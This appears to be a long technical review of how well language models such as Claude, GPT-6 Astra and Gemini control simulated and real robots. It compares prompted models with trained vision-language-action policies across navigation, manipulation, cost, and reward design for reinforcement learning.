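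But Opus 4.7 couldn't get the robot to fetch a beach ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball back towards the start, but without enough control to return it there. After some practice, people could fetch the ball by controlling the robot by hand, because they saw where the ball was going and adjusted. The programs they wrote for the task also failed, although a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that worked.

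Ilie and colleagues say that this progress didn't come from a concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. These results are therefore better evidence of general knowledge than the scores on desktop tasks, since at least OpenAI trains its models for computer use. But the training set may still have included robot data, and their statement covers only Anthropic's models up to mid-2026.

### Steering a robot that can already walk

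To test navigation, Berman and colleagues gave the models policy control of a simulated Go2. The model received images from a forward-facing camera and set the walking and turning speeds, while a pretrained network moved the legs. The eleven tasks included finding a hidden red ball, getting through a maze and returning to the start after the markers along the route had vanished.

Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100, and Opus 4.6 scored around 40. Opus 4.7 had about the same overall score as Opus 4.6, but it scored 24 points higher on noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. Its success rate at getting around invisible walls was 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

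The researchers also tried several visual aids, including a depth map over the camera image, a crosshair at its centre and a camera behind the robot. The depth map and crosshair made little difference. The rear camera raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

A compass, provided as a line of text with the robot's heading in degrees, helped in every configuration. In one task, the robot had to find a table about 25 feet away and walk up to it. If it sets off 10 degrees in the wrong direction and never corrects its course, it passes about 1.3 metres to one side of the table, which is too far for the real-world version of the task, where it had to get within a metre. The model can also use the compass to check whether a turn has gone as far as intended, which is hard to judge from two pictures of similar corridors.

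The compass is a modest aid, because a real robot can easily measure its own heading, though less accurately than a simulator can. The compass reading also leaves out the robot's position and what is in front of it. It still helped a lot, which suggests that the models often had a reasonable idea of what to do but had lost track of which way the robot was facing.

Trials with a real Go2 produced similar failures. With the crosshair on, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, judged it to be safely to the left, and walked the robot into the can, dragging it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the target table's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the office hallways by sight. Some passed the opening where they should have turned, while others identified their location as the next corridor before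 reaching it.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five recent Claude models in everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios, but with the robot they often failed to understand where they were or what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often such failures would happen in a home. But the results suggest that July's finding about spatial awareness still holds for these newer models.

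### A robot arm and a movable cursor

The arm, a Franka Panda with seven joints, worked on tasks adapted from LIBERO, a set of simulated kitchen-style tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model sent commands to move and turn the gripper, then received new pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors. It never received the objects' coordinates.

Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview the highest at 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models got further before they failed. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

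Aids had uneven effects here too. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects had little effect. It helped a great deal to give the model a cursor that it could move around the gripper camera's picture, with the software returning the name and distance of the object at that spot. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50).

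Unlike the compass, the cursor does a hard part of the task for the model by supplying object names and distances. If these come from the simulator, they are privileged state. A real robot would need an object detector and a depth sensor to get them, and both make errors. The cursor neither moves the arm nor plans anything, so the gain still shows that a large share of the failures came from not knowing exactly where things were.

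Another test suggests that newer models get more from images than older models do. Berman and colleagues replaced the images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older Claude models did better with the descriptions, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse.

The finding that direct control of the arm almost always fails no longer holds for later models. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) reports tests run in October on LIBERO-10, a set of ten of the longer LIBERO tasks. Without demonstrations or object coordinates, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 43%.

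The two studies aren't directly comparable. In October, a model gave a target position, and software moved the gripper there in a straight line, usually over about eleven control steps. The prompt also contained eight general rules, such as checking that an object rises with the gripper. These changes probably helped, but they can't explain most of the improvement, because Claude Opus 5 had the same software and rules and never got above 12%.

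Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, connects the jump to Astra's release on September 3 and to the spatial reasoning it showed in 3D modelling. This fits the July results from the compass and cursor tests, where better spatial information made the largest difference.

### When extra reasoning pays

In July, longer reasoning made little difference to most results. Newer models did worse on the toy problems when they could reason more, perhaps because they overcomplicated their controllers. Only GPT-5.4 improved significantly on the standing and balancing tests. On navigation, Mythos Preview scored 40.2 at its lowest adaptive reasoning setting and 54.1 at its highest, while Opus 4.6's scores varied by no more than 2.6 points. Berman and colleagues thought more reasoning alone was unlikely to fix the problems with low-level control.

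The October results look quite different. The table shows how often each model succeeded on LIBERO-10, with 100 attempts per setting:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 38% | 44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10% | 12% | 6% |

With 100 attempts, differences of a few points could be chance, including the apparent decline for Opus 5. The rise from 9% to 33% for Opus 5.5 is much too large to be chance, so July's finding no longer holds for the arm, at least with the strongest models. A likely explanation is that reasoning about a scene helps only if the model sees it accurately enough. Nobody has repeated the balance tests with these models at different levels of effort, and thinking longer would make the speed problem worse in those tests.

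### Overruling a trained policy

Berman and colleagues also paired the language models with a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is trained on robot demonstrations and turns camera images and an instruction into robot motions. The VLA, MolmoAct, proposed each movement of the arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

On the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but still worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further short of MolmoAct alone than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did, because it too often overruled proposals that would have worked.

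If the VLA alone succeeds in 85% of attempts and the supervisor spoils one in ten of those successes, the supervisor must rescue 57% of the failures to keep the success rate at 85%. Judging well when to leave the VLA alone therefore matters more than skill at moving the arm. The same arithmetic applies to a model that revises its own answers without an answer key.

To test whether the models could tell good proposals from bad ones, the researchers made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. The older Claude models and GPT-5.4 still followed its proposals fairly closely. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed them much less than on the familiar tasks, apparently because they detected that MolmoAct was failing. Even so, only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of the new tasks.

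When the VLA never succeeds on its own, a supervisor cannot lower its success rate, and a single success counts as an improvement. Each model also had only 36 attempts. The results on the new tasks therefore show that a strong language model can sometimes help a failing policy succeed, but not that it would improve one that usually works. Mythos Preview readily overruled MolmoAct, which helped on the new tasks but made performance worse on the old ones.

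By October, supervision had become more useful. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that results improved substantially over standalone control when Astra reviewed and corrected a VLA's proposed movements, although frequent reviews were expensive. Reviewing longer sequences at once gave a better balance between cost and success. Huxiu reports that such checks raised a success rate from 5.83% to 25.83% without new robot data or retraining. If the checks caused no new failures, they turned about a fifth of the original failures into successes.

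The July finding that a supervisor lowers performance therefore does not always hold. But the starting success rate here was 5.83%, close to that in the case where Mythos Preview already helped. Improving a VLA that succeeds 85% of the time would be a harder test for Astra.

Berman and colleagues point out that testing a language model alone will understate what it can do with a robot, because anyone who deploys a robot would normally give the model a competent controller. A firm choosing a system should also test the controller alone, since in July the controller alone would have been the better choice for familiar tasks.

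### A humanoid doing housework

In late November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, a test with a simulated G1, the humanoid that no model could get to stand up in July. The models work through a coding agent, so they can write and run programs. The ten household and industrial tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, making the winning move on a chessboard, carrying a box to a shelf and watering plants.

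For each task, a model first gets five practice episodes in different scenes. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout, and starts each one with a fresh copy of those files. This is a stricter test of learning than repeated attempts at one hallway, because a memorised list of movements would fail in a new room. The test isn't zero-shot, though, because the model has practised the task.

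GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7. These scores include partial credit. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and averaged about 26 points in the other 39. It got perfect scores on the tasks of playing the piano, using an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart.

Every model also walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. This would be a much greater advance on the July results if the models wrote the walking program themselves than if they steered a ready-made walking controller, which already worked with the four-legged robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* paired Astra with a separate, fast controller for the legs in its own humanoid tests. None of the ten tasks in AA-Robotics-Sim involves getting up from the floor, which every model failed to do in July.

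The models still failed at ordinary chores. Only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine by the end of an episode. Astra showed a similar pattern in tests on real robots in October. It was good at grasping objects on a table but had trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks.

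## Robot arms: prompted models against policies trained on demonstrations

Loading a dishwasher is mostly work for an arm and a gripper, and prompted language models have strong specialized competitors at this kind of work. VLAs such as π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, learn to move an arm from recordings of people operating robots. Williams traces the approach to RT-2, which Google researchers made in 2023 by training a language model that could already interpret images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. A VLA usually needs additional demonstrations of a new task to do it well. A prompted model doesn't need them, but it often relies on other help.

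### Lifting a cube with high-level and low-level commands

One way to use a slow language model is to have it write a program that calls ready-made tools for seeing and moving. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, tested this approach with different sets of commands. With high-level commands, a program that lifts a red cube can be very short:

```
position, orientation = sample_grasp_pose("red cube")
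open_gripper()
goto_pose(position, orientation, z_approach=0.1)
close_gripper()
goto_pose(position + [0, 0, 0.25], orientation)
```

The first line finds the cube and returns a suitable position for the gripper. The third moves the gripper there through a point 10 centimetres short of it, and the last raises the closed gripper by 25 centimetres. The model only has to put five steps in the right order, because the people who wrote the commands already solved the difficult parts.

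With low-level commands, the model has to write those parts itself:

1. Get a colour image, a depth image (the distance to whatever each pixel shows) and the camera's position.
2. Have SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in pictures, mark the pixels that belong to the red cube.
3. Pass the outline and the depth image to a grasp planner, which proposes gripper positions and scores them.
4. Choose a proposal and convert it from the camera's coordinates to the robot's.
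5. Calculate the joint angles for a point 10 centimetres above the cube, move there, and do the same for the grasp itself.
6. Close the gripper and repeat the calculation for a point higher up.

The programs also use a standard formula to work out where a pixel lies in space. If the pixel is at $(x, y)$ and the depth there is $z$, its position relative to the camera is

$$X=\frac{(x-c_x)\,z}{f_x},\qquad Y=\frac{(y-c_y)\,z}{f_y},$$

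where $(c_x, c_y)$ is the centre of the image and $f_x$ and $f_y$ are the focal lengths in pixels. Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels and the cube is 80 centimetres away. An error of 10 pixels then puts the gripper 1.3 centimetres off. The gripper could probably still pick up a cube 5 centimetres wide, but it would miss a small hole.

One program used this formula to check whether its lift had succeeded. It measured the height of the red pixels, counted anything above 15 centimetres as a success, and otherwise tried again.

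Neither version trains the language model to lift cubes. But SAM 3 and the grasp planner are trained, so specialized models still supply part of the skill, as they did in SayCan.

### Success falls as the ready-made commands disappear

In their benchmark, CaP-Bench, Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms. They ran 100 trials per task with each set of commands. Average success fell when they removed the exact object positions supplied by the simulator, fell again when they removed the high-level commands, and fell further when they removed the examples of how to use the low-level ones. Programs that crashed explain only part of the decline.

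None of the models matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials. The experts, seven of the paper's authors, used the same commands as the models. But they tested and debugged their programs, while each model had to write its program without seeing it run, so the gap reflects this difference as well as skill.

Most models improved when they could read a program's output and error messages before writing the next one. Adding camera images to this feedback made the results worse. Having a second model describe in words what had changed in the scene worked better. In Anthropic's July tests, only the older Claude models benefited from such descriptions, so the difficulty with images may have been a weakness of models from 2025.

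Fu and colleagues built a system called CaP-Agent0 from the methods that had worked. It uses written descriptions of the scene, merges several candidate programs into one, and has a library of nine helper functions. With only low-level commands, it performed about as well as or better than the expert code on four of the seven tasks. It could also respond when something went wrong, whereas the experts had to write a single fixed program.

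Fu and colleagues describe CaP-Agent0 as training-free, and nobody changed the models' weights. But the helper functions come from programs that had succeeded on the same seven tasks, so success signals from those tasks helped to select the functions, and the tasks were no longer new to the system. The functions are general, such as one that prefers grasps from above, and are probably useful for other tasks too.

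### When the objects move or the instruction changes

A comparison with VLAs used LIBERO-PRO, which alters the LIBERO tasks. In one kind of change, objects swap places. In the other, the scene stays the same but the instruction names a different object, for example a frying pan instead of a moka pot. The table shows how often each system succeeded in three groups of tasks:

| Task group | Objects moved: π0.5 | Objects moved: CaP-Agent0 | Instruction changed: π0.5 | Instruction changed: CaP-Agent0 |
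|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 17% | 22% | 1% | 18% |
| Goal | 38% | 26% | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | 20% | 12% | 1% | 14% |

CaP-Agent0 clearly did better than π0.5 when the instruction changed, but π0.5 did better in two of the three groups when the objects moved. Two older VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded under either change. CaP-Agent0 still failed at least 74% of the time in every group, so the result is stronger evidence that the VLAs had learned their tasks narrowly than that language models could control an arm well.

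Language models did have an advantage when a task required some reasoning. In a test with a real arm, the instruction was to put a blue cube on top of a yellow one, but the blue cube was at the bottom of a stack, with the yellow cube on it and a green one on top. In this physical version of Blocksworld, CaP-Agent0 worked out that it first had to take the stack apart.

### FAEA: 84.9% with exact positions and repeated attempts

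In January 2026, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (Tsui, Fang and Hwu) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 84.9% of the LIBERO tasks without any demonstrations. This much higher score seemed to put a prompted model level with VLAs. The system, FAEA, uses Anthropic's ordinary software for coding agents. The agent writes a script that moves the arm, runs it in the simulator, studies the result and revises the script until it completes the task or gives up.

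In one task, the agent had to put a black bowl on top of a cabinet, but its first script never lifted the bowl. It compared coordinates and found that the bowl had moved almost five centimetres by the time the gripper arrived, which meant the gripper was pushing it. The agent then checked where the fingertips were relative to the rim and changed the script so the gripper came straight down, and the fifth attempt succeeded.

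This is competent debugging, but a robot in a kitchen couldn't do it the same way. The simulator provided privileged state (the exact positions of the bowl and the gripper), reported whether each attempt had succeeded, and reset the scene after a failure. The prompt also included a working script from another LIBERO task.

The agent needed 2.2 to 9.7 attempts per task on average, depending on the group of tasks. With a limit of ten attempts, it solved 70.6% of the tasks. Without the limit, it solved 17 of the 35 tasks it had failed, which raised its success rate to 84.9%.

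Tsui and colleagues list π0 at 86.0% on LIBERO and another VLA, SmolVLA, at 88.75%. Those figures come from an earlier paper and measure something different from FAEA's score. A VLA's score is the share of attempts that succeed using only camera images, while FAEA's is the share of tasks for which the agent eventually found a working script. Repeated attempts can make a poor policy score very well. A policy that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in seven.

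Tsui and colleagues say the comparison isn't controlled, and they suggest using FAEA mainly to produce training data in simulation. The 84.9% result is good evidence that Claude can discover how to do a task in a simulator, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed on a real arm.

On ManiSkill3, a benchmark with objects in random positions, FAEA succeeded in 60 of 70 trials but failed all five that required inserting a peg in a hole. The agent had the exact positions of the peg and the hole, so poor vision can't explain those failures. Tsui and colleagues think an agent that spends seconds reasoning between commands can't make the fine adjustments that insertion needs.

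Peg insertion is hard for trained policies too. After 100 demonstrations, the best policy in the comparison succeeded 38% of the time when given exact positions and never when given camera images.

### Looking again after every few movements

In several systems from autumn 2026, the model chooses a few movements, looks at the result and then chooses again. Models had almost always failed to control an arm directly in Anthropic's July tests, but later models were much better at judging positions from images.

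Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MotorMind*, used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a fast general model that reads images. It issues commands such as "move forward by 12.2 millimetres", and ordinary control software carries them out. The same model also plans the task, watches for problems during a movement and judges whether each step has worked. The system has no separate model for finding objects or planning grasps. The table compares it with two VLAs that had been fine-tuned for LIBERO:

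| Change to the task | MotorMind | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Instruction worded differently | 58.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Different-looking objects | 46.7% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Objects in other places | 51.7% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| A different task in the same scene | 58.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

Without fine-tuning, both VLAs scored 0% on every test. After fine-tuning, they were nearly perfect on the tasks they had been trained on, and rewording the instructions or changing how the objects looked made little difference. They did badly when they had to reach to a different place or do a different task. A policy that ignored the instruction and repeated what it had learned to do in that scene would produce a similar pattern, so π0.5's 98.3% on reworded instructions doesn't show that it understands them.

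The scores for π0.5 also vary with who runs the test. It scored 23.3% on changed tasks here but less than 1% in the tests by Fu and colleagues, perhaps because the fine-tuning differed. The results for Fu and colleagues' own method are much closer. CaP-Agent0 averaged 16% on changed tasks in their paper, and Li and colleagues measured 16.7% for the CaP-X method with newer models.

On a real arm, MotorMind put an object in a bowl or box in 114 of 120 attempts. In half of the attempts, a person moved or replaced the object partway through. The tasks were simple, with three objects, but the system had no demonstrations of them, no exact positions and no repeated resets.

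### What one demonstration adds

In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control two simulated arms through a system called RoboDawn. RoboDawn accepts commands to move or turn a gripper by a chosen amount, and it draws a grid on the camera images to help the model locate things.

On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, Astra succeeded in 53.2% of attempts without a demonstration of the task and in 73.6% with one demonstration in the prompt. The trained policies had learned from 50 demonstrations per task, or 2,500 in all. π0.5 scored 46.0% and LingBot-VLA 50.4%. HarnessVLA, in which a language-model agent directs a VLA, reached 58.4%.

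The demonstrations showed tidy scenes, while the test scenes varied at random, which made the test harder for the trained policies than one in familiar surroundings. It is a fair test for a robot that will work in many homes, but less relevant to one that repeats the same job at the same table.

In RoboDawn, demonstrations seem to help mainly by showing how to do the task, rather than by explaining the command format. Even the zero-shot prompt includes a short guide that illustrates each command. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, removing this guide lowered the score from 47.0% to 44.0%, while adding one demonstration of the task raised it to 62.2%. Further demonstrations added little, with scores of 65.4% for four and 62.7% for eight.

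Williams reports that Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, a harder benchmark, ahead of π0.5 and MolmoAct2. Guo and colleagues report that specialist policies of this kind scored 19.3% or below after training on the benchmark's own data. Astra scored 22.6% in an earlier test with a different interface, 35.7% with RoboDawn, and 47.2% with RoboDawn and one demonstration. The interface alone may account for the 13-point difference between the first two scores, so reports of Astra's RoboDojo results should name the interface used.

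### How many demonstrations a VLA needs to catch up

In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many demonstrations prompting is worth. They used Qwen-3.8-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters that can read images, to control a real UR3 arm on six tasks, including picking up a cucumber, closing a laptop and folding a towel. Their method, explicit action-space grounding, draws the gripper's axes on the wrist camera's image and gives the model the distance to the nearest surface in the direction the gripper points. The model can then answer with a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation in degrees and a gripper setting.

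Without either the axes or the distance, the success rate fell from 79.4% to zero. A real robot can get both from a depth camera and its own joint readings, so they aren't privileged state. When the model didn't reason before acting, its success rate was only 11.7%.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned four VLAs on different numbers of demonstrations per task. The last column shows results after 50 demonstrations when the objects' positions, orientations or colours changed:

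| System | 10 demonstrations | 30 | 50 | 50, scene changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43.9% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 40.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 38.9% | 67.8% | 95.6% | 37.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1% | 66.1% | 88.9% | 28.1% |
| π0-FAST | 30.6% | 56.7% | 85.6% | 25.5% |

The prompted model, with no demonstrations, scored 79.4% in the original scenes and 77.3% in the changed ones. Yi and colleagues conclude that a VLA needs about 30 demonstrations to match it. This is roughly true of π0.5, but the other three VLAs were still 12 to 23 points behind at 30. With 50 demonstrations, all four beat the prompted model in the original scenes but did much worse than it in the changed ones, even though the researchers had deliberately varied the objects' positions while recording the demonstrations.

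The number would also differ for harder tasks. Prompting generally failed on a second set of tasks, such as hanging a cup on a peg or opening a drawer and putting something in it. On those, a VLA might do better than a prompted model after even a few demonstrations.

### The last few millimetres

In tests by Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robots, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. These are two of the most widely repeated results for Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 put the block in the bowl in 8 of 20 attempts. According to Huxiu, Astra received images from three cameras, one above the table and one on each of two arms, and gave the position and angle that each gripper should reach. Standard software then worked out the joint movements.

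With only 20 attempts per task, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99% with the bowl and from 3% to 30% with the puzzle, but the difference between the tasks is far too large to be chance. Astra usually found the round puzzle piece, gripped its knob and carried it close to the right slot, then failed to fit it in. Fitting the piece requires almost exact alignment, while a block can land anywhere in the bowl.

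RoboDawn showed a similar pattern on real arms with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It put a block in a basket in 9 of 10 attempts, stacked blocks in 5 of 10 and never folded a cloth neatly enough to count as a success. Guo and colleagues think folding was difficult partly because the gripper has to turn a lot, a kind of movement that text and pictures from the web seldom describe.

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on 182 manipulation tasks. The tasks come from existing benchmarks and are part of a larger set called the Embodied Agent Arena. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 47.8%, Gemini 4 Argon in 44.0%, Astra in 41.8% and Qwen-Max in 9.3%. The top three are too close to rank, and Gemini moves ahead of Opus if each source benchmark counts equally.

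Precision was again a problem. Opus picked up a cube, placed a sphere in a bin and stacked cubes, but it failed to insert a peg or a charger. The charger had to be within 5 millimetres of the right position and about 11 degrees of the right angle.

Many other failures were unrelated to fine movement. In one trial, the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash brought the gripper within 2.8 millimetres of its target position, but the gripper wasn't holding the sphere. In tests that required five goals in a row, Fable reached the first goal in most of its ten runs but never the third, while Astra reached the third in seven. Models also declared tasks finished too early, as RoboDawn did when it stopped pouring before the cup held enough liquid.

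Huang and colleagues found that the model rarely completed the task after fixing a program's errors. In 65 of the runs with five goals, a program crashed at some point. The model got its code running again in 62 of those runs but completed all five goals in only three. FAEA's debugging had worked much better, probably because FAEA could get the exact location of everything from the simulator and could start over.

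Most of these results come from groups testing their own harnesses, so independent tests are valuable. In October, Artificial Analysis previewed one called AA-Robotics v0.1, which it runs on physical arms in its own lab.

### Speed and the price of an attempt

VLAs are much faster than prompted models. In the LIBERO tests by Li and colleagues, π0.5 took about 6 seconds per attempt and MotorMind took 223. Guo and colleagues found that RoboDawn, running on Seed-2.1-Pro, took 9.7 seconds to plan every 2.1 seconds of movement, while π0.5 took about 0.1 seconds to plan 2.7 seconds of movement. A VLA can therefore plan its next movement during the current one, while an arm controlled by RoboDawn stands still most of the time.

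A faster language model reduces the pauses but makes worse decisions. When Li and colleagues asked models which kind of action should come next, Astra was right 60% of the time and took 8.7 seconds per question, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was right 36% of the time and took 0.28 seconds. In simulated tests with objects on a moving conveyor, which covered only five tasks, MotorMind with the faster model still succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for MolmoAct2 and 0% for π0.5. These results show that a prompted model can handle some movement if it makes frequent small decisions.

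Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test of selecting objects, while a classical control program succeeded in 30%. When Astra had to choose among predefined movements from text descriptions, its success rate was only 25% on an easier test, so ready-made commands are not always an advantage. Toropov estimates that Astra cost about $5 per attempt on a real two-armed robot. FAEA's costs were similar, at $0.80 to $4.08 to find a working script for each LIBERO task at Claude Opus 4.5 prices.

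Whether $5 per attempt is expensive depends on how often the robot will do the task. Suppose that recording 50 demonstrations and fine-tuning a VLA costs $1,000, and that running it afterwards costs almost nothing. Prompting is then cheaper overall for fewer than 200 attempts. A factory might make that many in a day, but a household might never need the same task done that often in the same setting. If a change in the setting means recording new demonstrations, prompting stays cheaper for more attempts.

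### The case for training on robots

Companies that train robot models argue that physical skill is the hard part. Physical Intelligence cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and mathematics are easy for machines but washing dishes is hard. It writes that language models can solve olympiad problems but "can't write down the answer with a pencil". Its example is the "Robot Olympics", roboticist Benjie Holson's list of everyday challenges such as spreading peanut butter and putting a key in a lock. Holson had expected them to take years, but Scientific American reports that a robot from a San Francisco company was doing them within months.

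*The Robots Build Now, Too*, from the robotics company Generalist, describes a model that watches a person build a small Lego structure and copies it, going "from pixels to 100Hz actions". The company writes that the task demands "sub-millimeter precision, careful re-grasps, nudges, and forceful interactions". A policy that outputs 100 actions a second can react while a brick is slipping, whereas Astra takes several seconds per decision and could respond only after the brick had slipped.

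The remark about the pencil now looks mistaken. Williams describes how Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm, and the fifth version was very good. But a brush that is a few millimetres off meets little extra resistance, so the painting doesn't answer the argument about precise contact. Huxiu calls Astra a general model without special training for robots, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training set included robot data.

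Demonstrations alone don't solve the contact problem either. Huxiu reports that Physical Intelligence's general robot model can easily pick up a screwdriver, but needs further RL on the robot to align it quickly and accurately with a tiny screw. Plugging in a network cable is difficult for the same reason. This supports the case for robot-specific training, because the improvement comes from practice on a physical robot, which a prompted model normally doesn't get.

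Researchers disagree about how long specialists will keep their advantage. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too slow and doesn't react enough to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, so the robot would need a smaller model whenever its internet connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks it's possible that one large model will both reason and act well.

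Recent results favour Zhang's view more than the September tests did. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks into one index. Language models ranked first and second in November, ahead of every dedicated robot model. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. Playground attributes the recent acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Both are newer than the models that failed at pegs and puzzle pieces, so those failures may already be out of date.

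Playground also finds that robots are still slow, that the smartest systems cost the most, and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If progress continues at the pace since September, it expects that within a year the best system will complete about 90% of the hardest tasks in one prominent test on physical robots, taking minutes per task and costing roughly $12. This forecast assumes that the pace of three exceptional months will continue.

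Yi and colleagues also fine-tuned their Qwen model, with the same commands, on demonstrations of the harder tasks that it generally couldn't do from a prompt. It then hung the cup in 43% of attempts, and put grapes in a drawer and closed it in 83%. Its average on the six hard tasks was 67%, slightly below the 70% of π0-FAST, which had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. A general model can apparently come close to a specialist's results on these tasks, but for now it needs demonstrations to do so.

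## Using a language model to train a specialist

A language model that can't hang a cup on a peg may still correctly identify which of two pictures shows the cup nearer the peg. That can be enough to train another system. The language model supplies rewards, demonstrations or starting knowledge, and a policy then learns the task by practising it. This is still task-specific training, but people may no longer have to record demonstrations or write a reward function.

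### How a preference becomes a reward

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues compared using a language model to choose actions with using one to train an RL agent. When GPT-4o chose every action, it did well only on the web tasks. They also had weaker open models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images, judge progress while an RL agent acted. Agents that learned from these judgements did well on the web tasks and generally also in Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. These agents performed about as well as agents trained on rewards that people had designed, without ever receiving the environments' own rewards.

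The method is easiest to follow in a small grid game where the player has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal:

1. Software takes pairs of observations at random from recorded games.
2. The language model picks the observation that shows more progress towards the goal, or answers that neither does.
3. A reward model, $r_\theta$, learns to score single observations so that the scores reproduce those choices.
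4. An RL agent plays the game and receives the score of each new observation as its reward.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the difference between two scores, $d=r_\theta(o_1)-r_\theta(o_2)$, and turns it into the probability that the language model prefers the first observation:

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Training raises the probability of each choice the language model made, and a tie counts as half a choice in each direction. If the language model prefers "key in hand" to "key on the floor" in nine of ten comparisons, the formula fits best when the first observation scores $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, more than the second.

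In the grid game, the learned reward marked picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. The agent needed a fraction of the practice it did when it was rewarded only at the goal. Asking the language model for a number instead of a comparison worked nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse in NetHack.

The judge can also mislead the agent. In NetHack, an earlier system divided each score by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen that observation, so the second sighting scored only an eighth as much as the first. Klissarov and colleagues got similar results without this formula by showing the judge sequences of observations and asking it to avoid repetitive ones. But performance collapsed when all the comparisons came from old games, probably because the agent's behaviour kept changing. On one MetaWorld task, the trained agent succeeded only 15% of the time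 because PaliGemma's interpretations of the pictures were poor. Fine-tuning it on about 100 captions written by GPT-4o helped a lot.

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*, asked a language model the simpler question of whether a single step has achieved a subgoal, such as picking up the key. The model also lists the subgoals itself. Each yes would earn the agent a bonus. They compared the model's answers with a person's on 256 steps from a MiniHack game and found them promising, but they didn't train a policy.

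Bonuses of this kind can change which policy is best. If the game let the player drop the key, an agent could earn more by picking it up over and over than by opening the door. A known remedy is to pay the change in a measure of progress, $\phi$, between the state before a step, $s$, and the state after it, $s'$:

$$\text{bonus}=\phi(s')-\phi(s).$$

Dropping the key then costs as much as picking it up earns. Pignatelli and colleagues' bonuses don't have this protection.

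### Rewards written as code

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write the reward function as a program. Given a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines its variables, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards. The researchers used RL to train a policy on each one. They then gave GPT-4 a record of how the parts of the best reward had changed during training, and it wrote 16 revisions of that reward. Each search had five rounds of 16 rewards, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 training runs per task.

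The revisions could fix serious mistakes. In one task, a robot hand had to turn an object. An early reward function increased with the distance between the fingertips and the object, which encouraged the hand to stay away. A later version replaced this term with one that grew as the fingers got closer, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast.

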